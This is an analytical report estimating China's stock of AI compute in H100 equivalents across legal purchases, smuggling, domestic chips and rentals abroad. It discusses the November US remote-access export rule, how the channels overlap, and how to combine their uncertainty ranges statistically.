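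Under the customer requirement, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre in any country if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials decide applications case by case. The location requirement applies to all advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the location requirement if they file reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says these reports are monthly.

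The exemption does not cover the customer requirement. The table shows how the two requirements seem to apply in practice.

| Data centre and customer | Licence for location | Licence for customer |
|---|---|---|
| Singaporean owner, Johor, no Chinese customers | Yes | No |
| American owner, Johor, no Chinese customers | No, but must report | No |
| American owner, Johor, large Chinese customer | No, but must report | Yes |
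| Japanese owner, Japan, large Chinese customer | No | Yes |
| Japanese owner, Japan, small Chinese customer | No | No |
| American owner, United States, large Chinese customer | No | Apparently not |

Oracle's Johor cluster belongs in the third row. Oracle can ship chips to Malaysia without a location licence, but it needs permission to keep ByteDance as a large customer.

The last row shows a significant gap. The rule controls exports and later transfers abroad, so it doesn't cover installing a chip in Texas. A Chinese company that rents computing capacity in the United States therefore still seems to be outside the rule, though US officials can question an American provider more easily than a foreign one. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

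"Significant" has a precise meaning. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) uses nearly the same conversion, equating 790 million units with roughly 50,000 H100s. A data centre using B300s, at 54,000 units each, would reach the threshold with about 220 chips, or three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) concludes that the threshold covers almost any AI data centre.

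A provider cannot easily avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several sites. Data centres count together if they share resources and balance work as a single system, and sites cooperating on a training run would presumably do both. Chinese companies would need nearly 900 unconnected data centres to rent even King's floor in blocks below the threshold.

The rule also covers chips that are already installed, though less firmly than new ones. If a data centre starts serving large Chinese customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator must get a licence. If it was already serving them, the owner or operator must get one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Under that wording, a provider without a licence risks losing its supply of new chips but is not ordered to disconnect anyone. A cloud company that expects to keep buying from Nvidia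 therefore has a strong reason to comply, while one that has all the chips it wants has much less to lose unless the government also blacklists it.

Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, are exempt. This could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose video apps depend on them. The same chips can train a language model, so enforcing the exemption means finding out what a customer is running, which is harder than finding out who the customer is.

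Front companies are the other obvious way around the rule. The government has tried to pre-empt them by requiring suppliers to investigate indirect ownership. According to *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), a supplier is presumed to know about a forbidden use if a foreign data centre will not or cannot disclose its ownership. This puts the risk on the seller, but a front company with convincing paperwork could still pass the check.

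The rule also doesn't stop foreign companies from running Chinese models. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to use, and Bresnick notes that at least 16 providers outside China offer its latest one. These providers' chips are not part of China's pool, because DeepSeek cannot train models on them. But they serve foreign users whom Chinese companies would otherwise have to serve with their own compute.

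### What lenders and providers have done since

Banks responded the fastest. Data centre operators in Southeast Asia borrow heavily to buy chips, and an operator that cannot get a US licence may be unable to repay. *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (The News International, 2026) reports that lenders increasingly want proof of the licence before a borrower can draw money for chips.

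Faisal, relaying a Bloomberg report of 25 November, lists four loans, worth $7.8 billion in total, that faced delays or extra reviews. None was reported cancelled. The largest, $6.6 billion, is for Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian facilities serve ByteDance among others. Citigroup and JPMorgan added a clause to that loan making the borrower responsible for complying with the export controls, and a breach could let the lenders declare a default. Bankers in Singapore expected loans for AI chips in the region to slow by six to twelve months. According to a Chinese financial news report, 中财网's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026), ByteDance's largest data-centre supplier, DayOne, has paused its plan to list shares in the United States.

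In early December the uncertainty was still delaying loans, because banks could not tell which operators would get licences (AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026)). Most of these effects are on capacity that does not exist yet. Operators of existing clusters have until February to obtain a licence, so the rule may have had very little effect so far on how much compute Chinese companies rent.

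The effect on future capacity could be large, but signed contracts are a poor measure of it. In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), a former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project says that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia might never materialise. He explains that operators reserve electricity well ahead of demand, half of it for Chinese customers, because locking in the price can be worth more than the penalty for not using the power. Some of that capacity might therefore not have materialised even without the rule.

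### Compute that others can switch off

A cloud company can end a customer's access within minutes if its government orders it to, and even a seven-year contract would offer the customer little protection.

Malaysia has shown how a host country could help cut off rented compute. On 24 November the US government blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, and Malaysian officials advised data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or provide services to them (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026). One of the seven, Speedmatrix, had reportedly been running Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba (Tan, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026). If the operator hosting those chips follows the advice, Alibaba loses the use of them even though it is not one of the seven. Malaysia has an incentive to cooperate because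 the rule threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

An owner also knows how many chips a customer has reserved and for how long, and it can measure their power use and network traffic. Thousands of chips that run at full load for weeks while constantly exchanging data are probably training a model, whereas chips that serve users tend to be busier at some hours than others. A government can use this information only if the owner shares it. King knew of no provider that told US officials even the total amount of compute it rented to Chinese companies.

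If the US government licensed Oracle to keep serving ByteDance, on condition that Oracle reported how ByteDance used the chips, China would have as much compute as before. But the cluster would no longer count as ungoverned, because officials could see how it was being used and withdraw the licence.

An estimate of what Chinese companies can train in peacetime should therefore include rented compute. An estimate for a serious confrontation with the United States should probably exclude most of it, which lowers ChinaTalk's total from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100e. The rented compute still available would be mainly in countries willing to defy the US government or rented through front companies.

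A cut-off also cannot undo finished training. If a developer regularly copies a partly trained model back to China, it loses only the work done since the last copy. The 90-day period in the November rule is long enough to complete many training runs, and a developer that expected to lose access would have good reason to use its rented chips for training before less urgent work.

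## Adding the channels without counting chips twice

The four channels combine into a national total through an accounting identity:

pool at a date = legal imports + smuggled chips + domestic chips − retired chips + rented capacity − overlaps

ChinaTalk fills in the four positive terms and in effect sets the other two to zero. In thousands of H100e at the end of 2025, its central figures give:

463 + 452 + 904 − 0 + 1,026 − 0 = 2,845

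Counting zero retired chips somewhat overstates the total. If China lost 10% of its imported chips a year, it would have lost about 80,000 H100e by the end of 2025, including 66,000 that it bought legally. Failures among Chinese-made chips would add to that. Rented capacity doesn't need the same deduction, because data centre owners usually replace broken chips, so the tenant's capacity stays the same.

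The assumption of zero overlap is harder to check. It is safe only if every term uses the same date and unit, and if each chip has one owner or user.

The date matters because the quantities grow quickly. The world stock has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, or 35% every three months. ChinaTalk published its estimate in spring 2026, and its rented figure depends on how much of the Johor cluster was running by then, but its counts for some small Chinese chipmakers stop in mid-2025. If rented capacity grew at the world's pace, a total of 1,026,000 H100e at the end of March would have been about 760,000 at the end of December.

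Assigning each chip to one user is difficult when customers share a data centre. ChinaTalk notes that American customers could presumably rent some of the capacity in its Chinese total. A reasonable solution is to count chips by the share of time each customer uses them. If ByteDance uses a chip for half the day and a Malaysian bank uses it for the other half, it counts as half a chip in China's total.

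### One chip in two channels

Nvidia's auditors could not find roughly 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips. These count as smuggled chips if they reached China, and as rented capacity if they stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese companies use them there. They may also be sitting unused in a warehouse, in which case they belong in neither category.

An estimator who doesn't know where the chips are can split them between the smuggling and rental estimates, but has to use the same split in both. Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of them reached China, with a midpoint of 25,000. Adding Epoch AI's smuggling estimate to a rental estimate that includes all 136,000 of Megaspeed's imports therefore counts about 25,000 chips (55,000 H100e) twice.

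The estimator has to remove the overlap before scaling up known smuggling cases to allow for undetected ones, because correcting the mistake afterwards is awkward. Suppose a census found all 50,000 chips running in Malaysia for Chinese customers. Rented capacity would rise by 55,000 H100e. At the midpoint assumptions used earlier, the smuggling estimate would fall by 178,000, since each H100e of alleged smuggling adds 3.2 H100e to that estimate (0.8 ÷ 0.25). The national total would drop by more than 120,000 H100e even though no chip had moved.

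Other chips can end up in two channels because a smuggled chip can also be rented out. Grunewald relays a report, based on Chinese financing filings, that Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. According to the report, the servers belong to a drone distributor that got them through a subsidiary of an online liquor retailer. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, these chips belong only in the smuggled channel, because the rented channel covers capacity abroad. A rental estimate based on press reports could easily include them by mistake.

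The H200s that ByteDance and Tencent received in 2026 could also be counted twice. The companies bought them under licence, but Beijing told them to keep the hardware outside the mainland, so their engineers presumably use it remotely. These chips should count once, as legal purchases.

Legal and smuggled chips can overlap too. If a Chinese company bought an A100 lawfully in 2021 and sold it to a dealer three years later, the chip would be counted in Nvidia's revenue and might be counted again in the dealer's sales of restricted chips. The vendor formula behind the resale estimates has no term for such second-hand chips. About a third of the chips in the CNAS estimate for 2024 were A100s, so the overlap may not be trivial.

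### Several records of the same chips

A smuggled Supermicro server can appear in an American indictment, a reporter's account of a Chinese dealer's stock, and customs statistics. Each record is useful for estimating how many chips arrived, but adding their counts together would count the server three times.

Epoch AI's lists of diversion and resale cases share five cases, which involve about 9,300 chips. The Supermicro charges and the Financial Times report on smuggling in the spring and summer of 2025 may overlap by much more. Prosecutors say that $510 million worth of Supermicro servers reached China in April and May 2025. At Epoch AI's price for those servers, about $17,700 per H100e, that would be 29,000 H100e, or two thirds of the 44,000 in the newspaper's report. The actual overlap could be anywhere from zero to 29,000, because the newspaper repeatedly mentioned Supermicro products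 but also found Dell and Asus servers, and didn't give proportions. Epoch AI adds that even Supermicro's exact share wouldn't show how large the overlap is, because smaller smugglers also handled Supermicro servers.

For this reason Epoch AI averages its diversion and resale estimates, whose medians are 530,000 and 700,000 H100e. Adding them would give 1.23 million, nearly twice its combined estimate of 660,000. Once ChinaTalk's figures for legal and domestic chips are included, the mistake would raise the estimate of total compute inside China from 2.0 million H100e to 2.6 million.

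To check whether adding two figures would count chips twice, we can follow one chip from the factory to its user and see whether both figures would include it. Every smuggled chip should be in both the diversion total and the resale total, so these totals estimate the same quantity. ChinaTalk is right to add its smuggling figures for 2024 and 2025, because no chip can arrive for the first time in both years.

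The $3.2 billion gap that Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian trade records covers 2024 and 2025, the same years as Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. That estimate is already meant to include any smuggled chips behind the gap, so an analyst could use the gap to check the estimate but not add it to the total. The $11 billion in trade that Nanos and colleagues found for 2026 mostly took place after the period that estimate covers. It also excludes chips that Malaysian companies buy and rent out remotely, so an analyst could add it to rented capacity without counting those chips twice.

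Dies can also be counted twice, once on their own and again inside finished chips. Longterm Wiki's summary of RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the dies that TSMC made for Huawei at about three million, equivalent to about one million H100s. Most of these dies are probably already inside the Ascends that ChinaTalk included in its 904,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips. Those Ascends would have used about 2.4 million dies if one chip in five failed in packaging. Adding the million H100e to ChinaTalk's figure would more than double the domestic channel, but most of the increase would probably be double counting.

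If TSMC supplied all 2.4 million dies, Huawei had about 600,000 left. At the same failure rate, those could become 240,000 more 910Cs, worth 185,000 H100e. They can't run anything until Huawei finds memory for them, so they should not be in the total before then. An Ascend that contains smuggled memory should be counted once, as a Chinese-made chip.

### Chip counts, yearly additions and stocks

ChinaTalk counted the 140,000 chips in CNAS (2025) as 140,000 H100e, which added about 37,000 H100e to its figures. The error is small, at 8% of its smuggled total and just over 1% of its national total. The same mistake could matter much more with a different mix of chips, since 140,000 H20s equal 21,000 H100e and 140,000 B200s equal 350,000 H100e.

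CNAS also estimated that smuggled chips made up 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, again as a median. Epoch AI describes its own median as roughly a third of China's total compute. The CNAS figure is a share of one year's additions, while Epoch AI's is a share of the total, so the difference between them doesn't show that smuggling became three times as important.

A fairer comparison uses the chips added in each year. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 H100e of chips were smuggled into China. China also bought about 60,000 H100e of H20s legally, and Huawei made about 550,000 H100e of Ascends if SemiAnalysis's production figures are right. Smuggled chips make up 44% of that total. Including the smaller Chinese chipmakers would lower the share a little. Some of the difference from CNAS's 10% must come from the methods, since the two models also give different figures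 for 2024.

ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports a forecast by the Institute for Progress that Chinese companies will have remote access to 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's total for all four channels at the end of 2025 is also 2.8 million. The forecast covers only one channel, two years later, so the match is a coincidence and neither figure confirms the other.

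### Totals under the three meanings of "ungoverned"

The table applies the three counts to ChinaTalk's central figures for the end of 2025.

| Count | Smuggled | Bought legally | Chinese-made | Rented abroad | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit | 452,000 | – | – | – | 0.45 million |
| Possession | 452,000 | 463,000 | 904,000 | – | 1.8 million |
| Access | 452,000 | 463,000 | 904,000 | 1,026,000 | 2.8 million |

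Correcting the CNAS conversion and the apparent error in the value of AMD's MI308X would lower each of the two larger totals by about 50,000 H100e. That is far less than the uncertainty in the estimates, since ChinaTalk's 90% interval for the access count alone runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

Which compute counts as illicit is partly a legal question. The table treats past rentals as lawful, but BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies. If courts decided that all past rentals had been illegal, the illicit count would rise from 0.45 million to nearly 1.5 million H100e, but the compute available to China would not change.

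A government choosing between stopping smuggling and stopping foreign rentals could reach opposite answers depending on which count it uses. In the access count, rented capacity is 36% of the total and smuggled chips are 16%, so rentals look like the better target. In the possession count, smuggled chips are 25% of the total and ending rentals removes nothing. A government worried about what Chinese companies can train next year should probably start with rentals. One preparing for a long confrontation, in which it would cut off rented chips anyway, has more reason to concentrate on smuggling.

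These percentages probably overstate what either policy would achieve, because a company that loses its rented chips may look for smuggled ones instead. Epoch AI thinks something similar happened in 2025, when the US government stopped H20 sales and gave Chinese buyers a stronger incentive to smuggle. The identity describes the pool at one date, so we can't use it to predict how buyers will react when a channel closes.

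Claims about the importance of smuggling also depend on which count is used. Epoch AI says the upper end of its estimate, 1.6 million H100e, would mean that smugglers had supplied most of China's AI compute. With ChinaTalk's figures for the other channels, 1.6 million would be 54% of the possession count but 40% of the access count. Grunewald uses the access count when he writes that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's compute. Based on ChinaTalk's figures, that share is 52%.

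Governance features in future chips would not cover any of the 1.8 million H100e already in China. A planner who counted only the illicit chips would miss three quarters of that total and everything Huawei makes from now on.

The American lead also depends on which chips are counted. According to King, the main US cloud companies account for about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold since 2022. Their share is 8.8 times the compute China possesses and 5.6 times ChinaTalk's total for the compute China can access. But the second ratio counts rented chips, such as one Oracle rents to ByteDance, on both sides. If all the rented chips belonged to American companies, counting them only on the Chinese side would lower the ratio to 5.3.

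Such ratios compare whole industries, including the chips that serve users. RAND argues that export controls affect a country's total compute more than they affect any individual training run, since a country can fall far behind in total compute and still have enough for a few competitive models.

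## Combining the uncertainty of the channels

ChinaTalk gives its total of 2.8 million H100e a 90% chance of lying between 1.8 million and 4.8 million. Adding up the ends of its four channel ranges produces almost the same figures:

low ends: 395,000 + 193,500 + 560,000 + 600,000 = 1,748,500

high ends: 570,000 + 1,345,000 + 1,100,000 + 1,800,000 = 4,815,000

The result is a 90% interval only if all four estimates err in the same direction. If their errors are unrelated, the same inputs give an interval of about 2.2 million to 4.0 million.

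### Why medians and interval ends don't add up

A median is the middle outcome, with higher and lower values equally likely. Suppose two smuggling rings each have a 60% chance of having moved 100,000 chips and a 40% chance of having moved 500,000. The median for each ring is 100,000. But if the rings are unconnected, the chance that both moved the smaller number is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. The most likely outcome is that one ring moved 100,000 and the other 500,000. Their total of 600,000 is also the combined median, which is three times the sum of the separate medians.

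Means, however, can be added whether or not the rings are connected. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives a mean of 260,000 for each ring, so the mean for the pair is 520,000.

Estimates of China's compute are skewed more mildly. Smuggling could be several times the median but cannot be below zero, so the mean is higher than the median. In Epoch AI's comparison of smuggling estimates, the median is 136,000 chips for 2024 in the CNAS estimate and 216,000 for 2025 in ChinaTalk's. These add up to 352,000, but because of the skew, the median for the two years combined is 378,000.

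If the channels are unrelated, adding the ends of their 90% intervals gives too wide a 90% interval for the total. Each quantity has a 5% chance of being below the low end of its interval, so the chance that all four are that low is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. The total could also fall below the sum of the low ends if one channel were extremely low and the others moderately low, but that is rare too, because a low value in one channel is usually partly offset by an average or high value in another. In Epoch AI's comparison, adding the ends for the two years would give 140,000 to 1,160,000 chips, whereas the combined interval is 191,000 to 1,012,000.

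Medians and the ends of ranges do add up when the quantities always rise and fall together. If the two rings always moved the same number of chips, the total would have a 60% chance of being 200,000, so the median would also be 200,000. The US Geological Survey (USGS) assumes this when it adds up oil and gas deposits, as it states in a note to the results in its *Assessment of Undiscovered Oil and Gas Resources in the Lower Indus Basin*. Its *Assessment of Undiscovered Continuous and Conventional Oil and Gas Resources* (2026), which covers part of Texas and New Mexico, gives low ends of 181, 43, 215 and 31 million barrels for four shale-oil areas, and a low end for all four that is exactly their sum, 470 million.

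ChinaTalk built its smuggling range in the same way, adding the two years' low estimates (17,500 + 176,000) and their high estimates (780,000 + 565,000). This assumes, probably unintentionally, that if the estimate for 2024 is too low, the estimate for 2025 is too low as well.

Crovelli (1985), in *Comparative study of aggregations under different dependency assumptions*, tested how much assumptions about dependence affect estimates of the world's undiscovered oil. He added up the estimates for the same basins four times, treating the basins as dependent everywhere, only within continents, only within countries, and not at all. The mean stayed the same, but the interval narrowed at each step.

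### Recalculating the interval

The calculation for China starts by fitting a lognormal distribution to each channel's range. In a lognormal distribution, the true value is as likely to be double the median as half of it. This suits quantities that come from multiplying several uncertain factors. The two ends of a 90% interval, *low* and *high*, determine everything else:

median = √(low × high)

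σ = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 3.29

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

standard deviation = mean × √(e^(σ²) − 1)

Here σ measures relative spread, and the standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the mean. The 3.29 is twice 1.645, because 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre. For smuggling, the median is √(193,500 × 1,345,000) ≈ 510,000 and σ is 0.59, so the mean is about 607,000. ChinaTalk does not attach a probability to its range for rented compute, so the calculation treats it as a 90% interval, like the other channels' ranges. The table gives all four channels in thousands of H100e.

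| Channel | 90% interval | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally | 395–570 | 474 | 477 | 53 |
| Smuggled | 194–1,345 | 510 | 607 | 391 |
| Chinese-made | 560–1,100 | 785 | 802 | 166 |
| Rented abroad | 600–1,800 | 1,039 | 1,099 | 377 |

The means add up to 2,985,000. Standard deviations don't add, but for independent quantities their squares, called variances, do:

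√(53² + 391² + 166² + 377²) ≈ 570, or 570,000 H100e

This is much less than the roughly 990,000 from adding the standard deviations directly. A range of 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean, 2.0 to 3.9 million, ignores the skew. Crovelli dealt with the same problem by fitting a shifted lognormal curve to the mean, variance and skewness of his total. Applied to China, his method gives a median of 2.9 million and a 90% interval of 2.2 to 4.0 million.

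The new interval is two fifths narrower than the published one. If the channels were independent, ChinaTalk's range would have about a 99% chance of containing the total.

The lognormal curve fits Chinese-made chips worst. ChinaTalk's central figure of 904,000 is closer to the top of its range than to the bottom, while the fitted median is 785,000. Using a separate curve on each side of the published medians raises the mean for Chinese-made chips by about 60,000 and lowers the mean for smuggling by about 30,000, so the total barely changes.

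The same method gives the possession count, which excludes rented compute, a median of 1.8 million H100e and a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.7 million. Adding the channels' low ends together and their high ends together would have given a range of 1.1 to 3.0 million.

### Whether the errors move together

Independence is a strong assumption, though analysts often make it by default. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) argue in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* that the relationships between inputs may matter as much as the inputs' ranges. They list the belief that analysts can ignore those relationships among the field's "pernicious myths". Smart (2014) warns in *Robust Default Correlation for Cost Risk Analysis* that assuming independence leads analysts to underestimate total risk significantly, and he recommends a default correlation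 when the real one is unknown.

Assuming independence also makes an estimate look more certain when the analyst divides it into more parts. According to *An Overview of Correlation*, a paper on the costs of large projects, the relative spread of a total shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when its *n* parts are uncorrelated. Splitting rented compute into four equal, independent regions, each with the same relative uncertainty as the whole, would halve the total's relative spread without any new evidence. For this reason, Epoch AI's smuggling model applies a single market-wide shock to all of 2025. Independent draws for the periods before, during and after the H20 ban would have made 2025 look more certain than 2024, which had only one draw.

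Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (always in opposite directions) to 1 (always in step). Each pair of channels adds this term to the variance of the total:

2 × correlation × first standard deviation × second standard deviation

A negative correlation therefore narrows the interval and a positive one widens it.

The main reason to expect negative correlations between channels is that buyers can substitute one for another. The 2025 ban on H20 sales encouraged smuggling, and Epoch AI thinks it probably also raised demand for Chinese chips. Revenue at the chipmaker Cambricon grew more than fivefold that year, and the average price of its main chip rose by about 26%.

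But substitution hardly affects the interval for the end of 2025, because analysts know fairly well how many chips China had bought legally. Even a correlation of −0.5 between legal purchases and smuggling would only lower the standard deviation of the total from 571,000 to 552,000. The ban is a reason to raise the central estimate of smuggling for 2025, but not to assume that an analyst who has slightly overcounted H20s has probably undercounted smuggled B200s.

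Substitution between legal purchases and smuggling matters much more in a forecast. If China is equally likely to buy 890,000 H200s or none, the standard deviation of legal purchases is 445,000. Combining this with the present uncertainty in smuggling gives a standard deviation of 592,000 if the two are independent, but 421,000 if their correlation is −0.5.

Grunewald's model of China's compute estimates smuggling as a share of the compute that China gets by other routes, so the estimate rises when those routes supply more. Grunewald acknowledges that this is backwards. Buyers with a legal supply have less need of smugglers, but if the share were 30%, buying another 500,000 H200s legally would raise estimated smuggling by 150,000 H100e. The total would also be 1.3 times the other compute, so any error in the other channels would grow by 30%, when substitution should offset part of it.

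Several shared causes have the opposite effect. Strong demand for AI in China would raise both smuggling and rentals. Both channels also contain many of Nvidia's newest chips, so a mistake in converting those chips to H100e would affect both estimates. Both estimates also include an allowance for undiscovered deals. If journalists are worse at finding hidden deals than analysts assume, both allowances are probably too small.

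The table shows how the 90% interval changes with the correlation, in millions of H100e.

| Assumption | Low end | Median | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling and rentals at −0.5, all others independent | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| All channels independent | 2.2 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Every pair at 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Every pair at 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| All channels in perfect step | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.8 |

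Choosing a row takes judgement, but analysts can do so systematically. According to *Aggregation of carbon dioxide sequestration storage assessment units*, a sound total requires a distribution for each part and a table of the correlations between the parts. Four channels have six correlations, one for each pair. USGS's *Aggregation and Dependency* describes how geologists estimated the correlation between each pair of oil or gas prospects. They rated it as high (0.9), moderate (0.5) or low (0.1) on three geological attributes and averaged the ratings.

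Chip channels would also need negative ratings. For smuggling and rentals, an analyst might choose 0.5 for errors in chip conversion, 0.5 for undiscovered deals and −0.5 for substitution. The average is 0.17, close to the third row of the table. A small positive correlation seems the most realistic assumption for the 2025 stock. Other pairs of channels matter less because legal purchases and Chinese-made chips have much smaller standard deviations.

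### Which estimate most needs improving

Each channel's share of the total variance shows where better information would help most. If the channels are independent, smuggling accounts for 47% of the variance, rented compute for 44%, Chinese-made chips for 8% and legal purchases for 1%. Perfect knowledge of China's legal purchases would barely reduce the uncertainty of the total.

Eliminating a channel's uncertainty narrows the interval by a smaller percentage than the channel's share of the variance, because the interval's width depends on the square root of the variance. Knowing exactly how many chips smugglers had moved would reduce the standard deviation of the total by 27%, from 571,000 to 416,000. Knowing China's own production exactly would reduce it by 4%.

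The variance shares depend on the range assumed for each channel, and ChinaTalk's range for rented compute is probably too narrow. King's floor for rented compute is 670,000, and the total would be 2.7 million if reporters have found only a quarter of all rentals. With those two figures as the 90% interval, rented compute would account for 70% of the variance and smuggling for 25%. The interval for the national total, still assuming the channels are independent, would be 2.3 to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk's high end of 4.8 million may therefore be about right, even though it comes from adding the channels' high ends.

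To avoid assigning probabilities, an analyst could treat King's floor and her ceiling of 9 million as limits. Ferson and colleagues point out that the correlation between two inputs usually stops mattering when one of them is only an interval. Adding King's limits to the possession count gives 2.1 to 11.7 million H100e, which is too wide to be much use to a planner.

Rented compute looks like the best subject for further research. It may well be the largest source of uncertainty, and it is easier to measure than smuggling because a government could require cloud companies to report what they rent out.

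The detection rate accounts for most of the uncertainty in the smuggling estimate. When an estimate multiplies or divides several factors, the squares of their σ values add. In Epoch AI's diversion model, σ is about 0.54 for the detection rate, 0.13 for the accuracy of reports and 0.20 for the share of alleged chips that reached China. The detection rate therefore contributes 0.54² out of 0.54² + 0.13² + 0.20², or more than four fifths of the variance. Establishing exactly how many Supermicro servers arrived would reduce the uncertainty far less than finding out what fraction of smuggling investigators miss.

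### Guessed ranges and significant figures

Most of these ranges are judgements. Running a simulation with more draws calculates more exactly what they imply, but adds no evidence about the ranges themselves. ChinaTalk estimated smuggling in 2025 using 200,000 random draws, enough that chance would shift the median by only about 300 H100e between runs. The median shifted by 72,000 H100e when ChinaTalk changed one assumption in response to the Supermicro charges.

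A wide interval can still be too narrow. In 2023, CNAS gave a range of thousands to tens of thousands of smuggled chips a year, which lies entirely below its later median for 2024. Legitimate sales can be hard to estimate too. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, about 1.8 times the 1.4 million that Amazon disclosed a month later. The estimate was too high even though Amazon had no reason to hide its data centres and Epoch AI could observe the largest by satellite.

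A standard practice in expert elicitation, the structured collection of expert judgements, is to include test questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. Past company disclosures would make good test questions for chip analysts. An analyst whose 90% intervals contain the answer only half the time should give wider ones, or the organisers should give that analyst's estimates less weight when they combine the results. Asking for the low and high values before the central one also helps, since people who start from a central figure tend to stay too close to it.

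Correlations are harder to judge directly than ranges, but an expert can answer a conditional question. An interviewer could ask for a central estimate of rented compute, then ask how it would change if smuggling turned out to be 1.3 million H100e, the top of its range. An expert who kept the estimate at 1.04 million would be treating the two as independent, while raising it to about 1.37 million would imply a correlation of 0.5. The US Government Accountability Office's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* covers both collecting data on uncertainty and the correlation between cost elements.

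The published figures are far more precise than the evidence behind them. ChinaTalk writes that China probably bought around 197,789 A100s, but describes its A100 estimate as among its least certain for legal purchases. It calculates its national total of 2.8 million H100e from demand, so the total depends on the share of China's chips that are working at any moment. ChinaTalk says that changing this share by one percentage point moves the total by about 186,000 H100e. That is an average over its range of 10% to 30%; near its central value of 20%, the change is about 140,000. The second digit of the total therefore depends on knowing the share to within a percentage point, and ChinaTalk chose the share partly on the basis of conversations.

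Keeping extra digits during a calculation prevents rounding errors from building up, but the final result should be rounded. The total has a standard deviation of more than half a million, which justifies only one significant figure. China could use about 3 million H100e at the end of 2025, and probably between 2 million and 5 million.

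## Published totals and independent checks

Published totals for China's AI compute range from about 1 million to 4.6 million H100e. The highest is from the Institute for Progress (IFP) report *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (October 2026). *"중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026) dates that figure to the end of 2026 and gives IFP's shares for two of the channels, 24% for rented chips and 22% for smuggled ones. ServerNews reports that the total covers all four channels, but dates it to October. China's pool probably grows by about 8% in two months, so the choice of date changes the estimate by about 350,000 H100e.

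| Estimate | Date | Channels covered | Total | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ownership data | End of 2025 | Legal imports and Huawei's chips | Just over 5% of world compute, about 1 million H100e | – |
| Epoch AI, smuggling report | End of 2025 | All except rented | 1.8–2.0 million H100e (implied) | – |
| ChinaTalk, supply | End of 2025 | All four | 2.8 million H100e | 1.8–4.8 million |
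| ChinaTalk, demand | About the end of 2025 | All four | 2.8 million H100e | 1.9–5.6 million |
| Chinese government | End of 2025 | Not stated | 1,590 exaflops | – |
| IFP | End of 2026 | All four | 4.6 million H100e | – |
| Grunewald | November 2026 | All four | No total; smuggled and rented chips are almost half | – |

### Why the totals differ

Epoch AI's ownership figure of "just over 5%" is low because it covers only chips bought legally and chips from Huawei, not those from other Chinese chipmakers. ChinaTalk counts 463,000 H100e bought legally and 701,000 from Huawei, which together make up 5.8% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide. This is close to Epoch AI's figure but only weakly confirms it, because ChinaTalk took most of those counts from Epoch AI.

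Epoch AI and ChinaTalk also agree on the amount of compute inside China. Epoch AI describes the smuggling in its alleged cases, 282,000 H100e, as roughly a quarter of what China got from legal purchases and its own factories, so those two sources supplied about 1.1 million H100e. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling gives 1.8 million. This matches ChinaTalk's count of the compute in China's possession, although Epoch AI's total includes more smuggled chips and fewer from the other two sources.

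IFP's total is 1.8 million H100e higher than ChinaTalk's. The table divides that gap by channel, in thousands of H100e, using the two shares IFP gives.

| Channel | ChinaTalk, end of 2025 | IFP, end of 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026 | 1,104 | +78 |
| Smuggled | 452 | 1,012 | +560 |
| Bought legally or made in China | 1,367 | 2,484 | +1,117 |
| Total | 2,845 | 4,600 | +1,755 |

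One year's new supply can account for the entire increase in the last channel. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100e in 2026, other Chinese firms might add 220,000, and Nvidia's revenue implies up to 109,000 licensed H200s, for a total of about 1.2 million.

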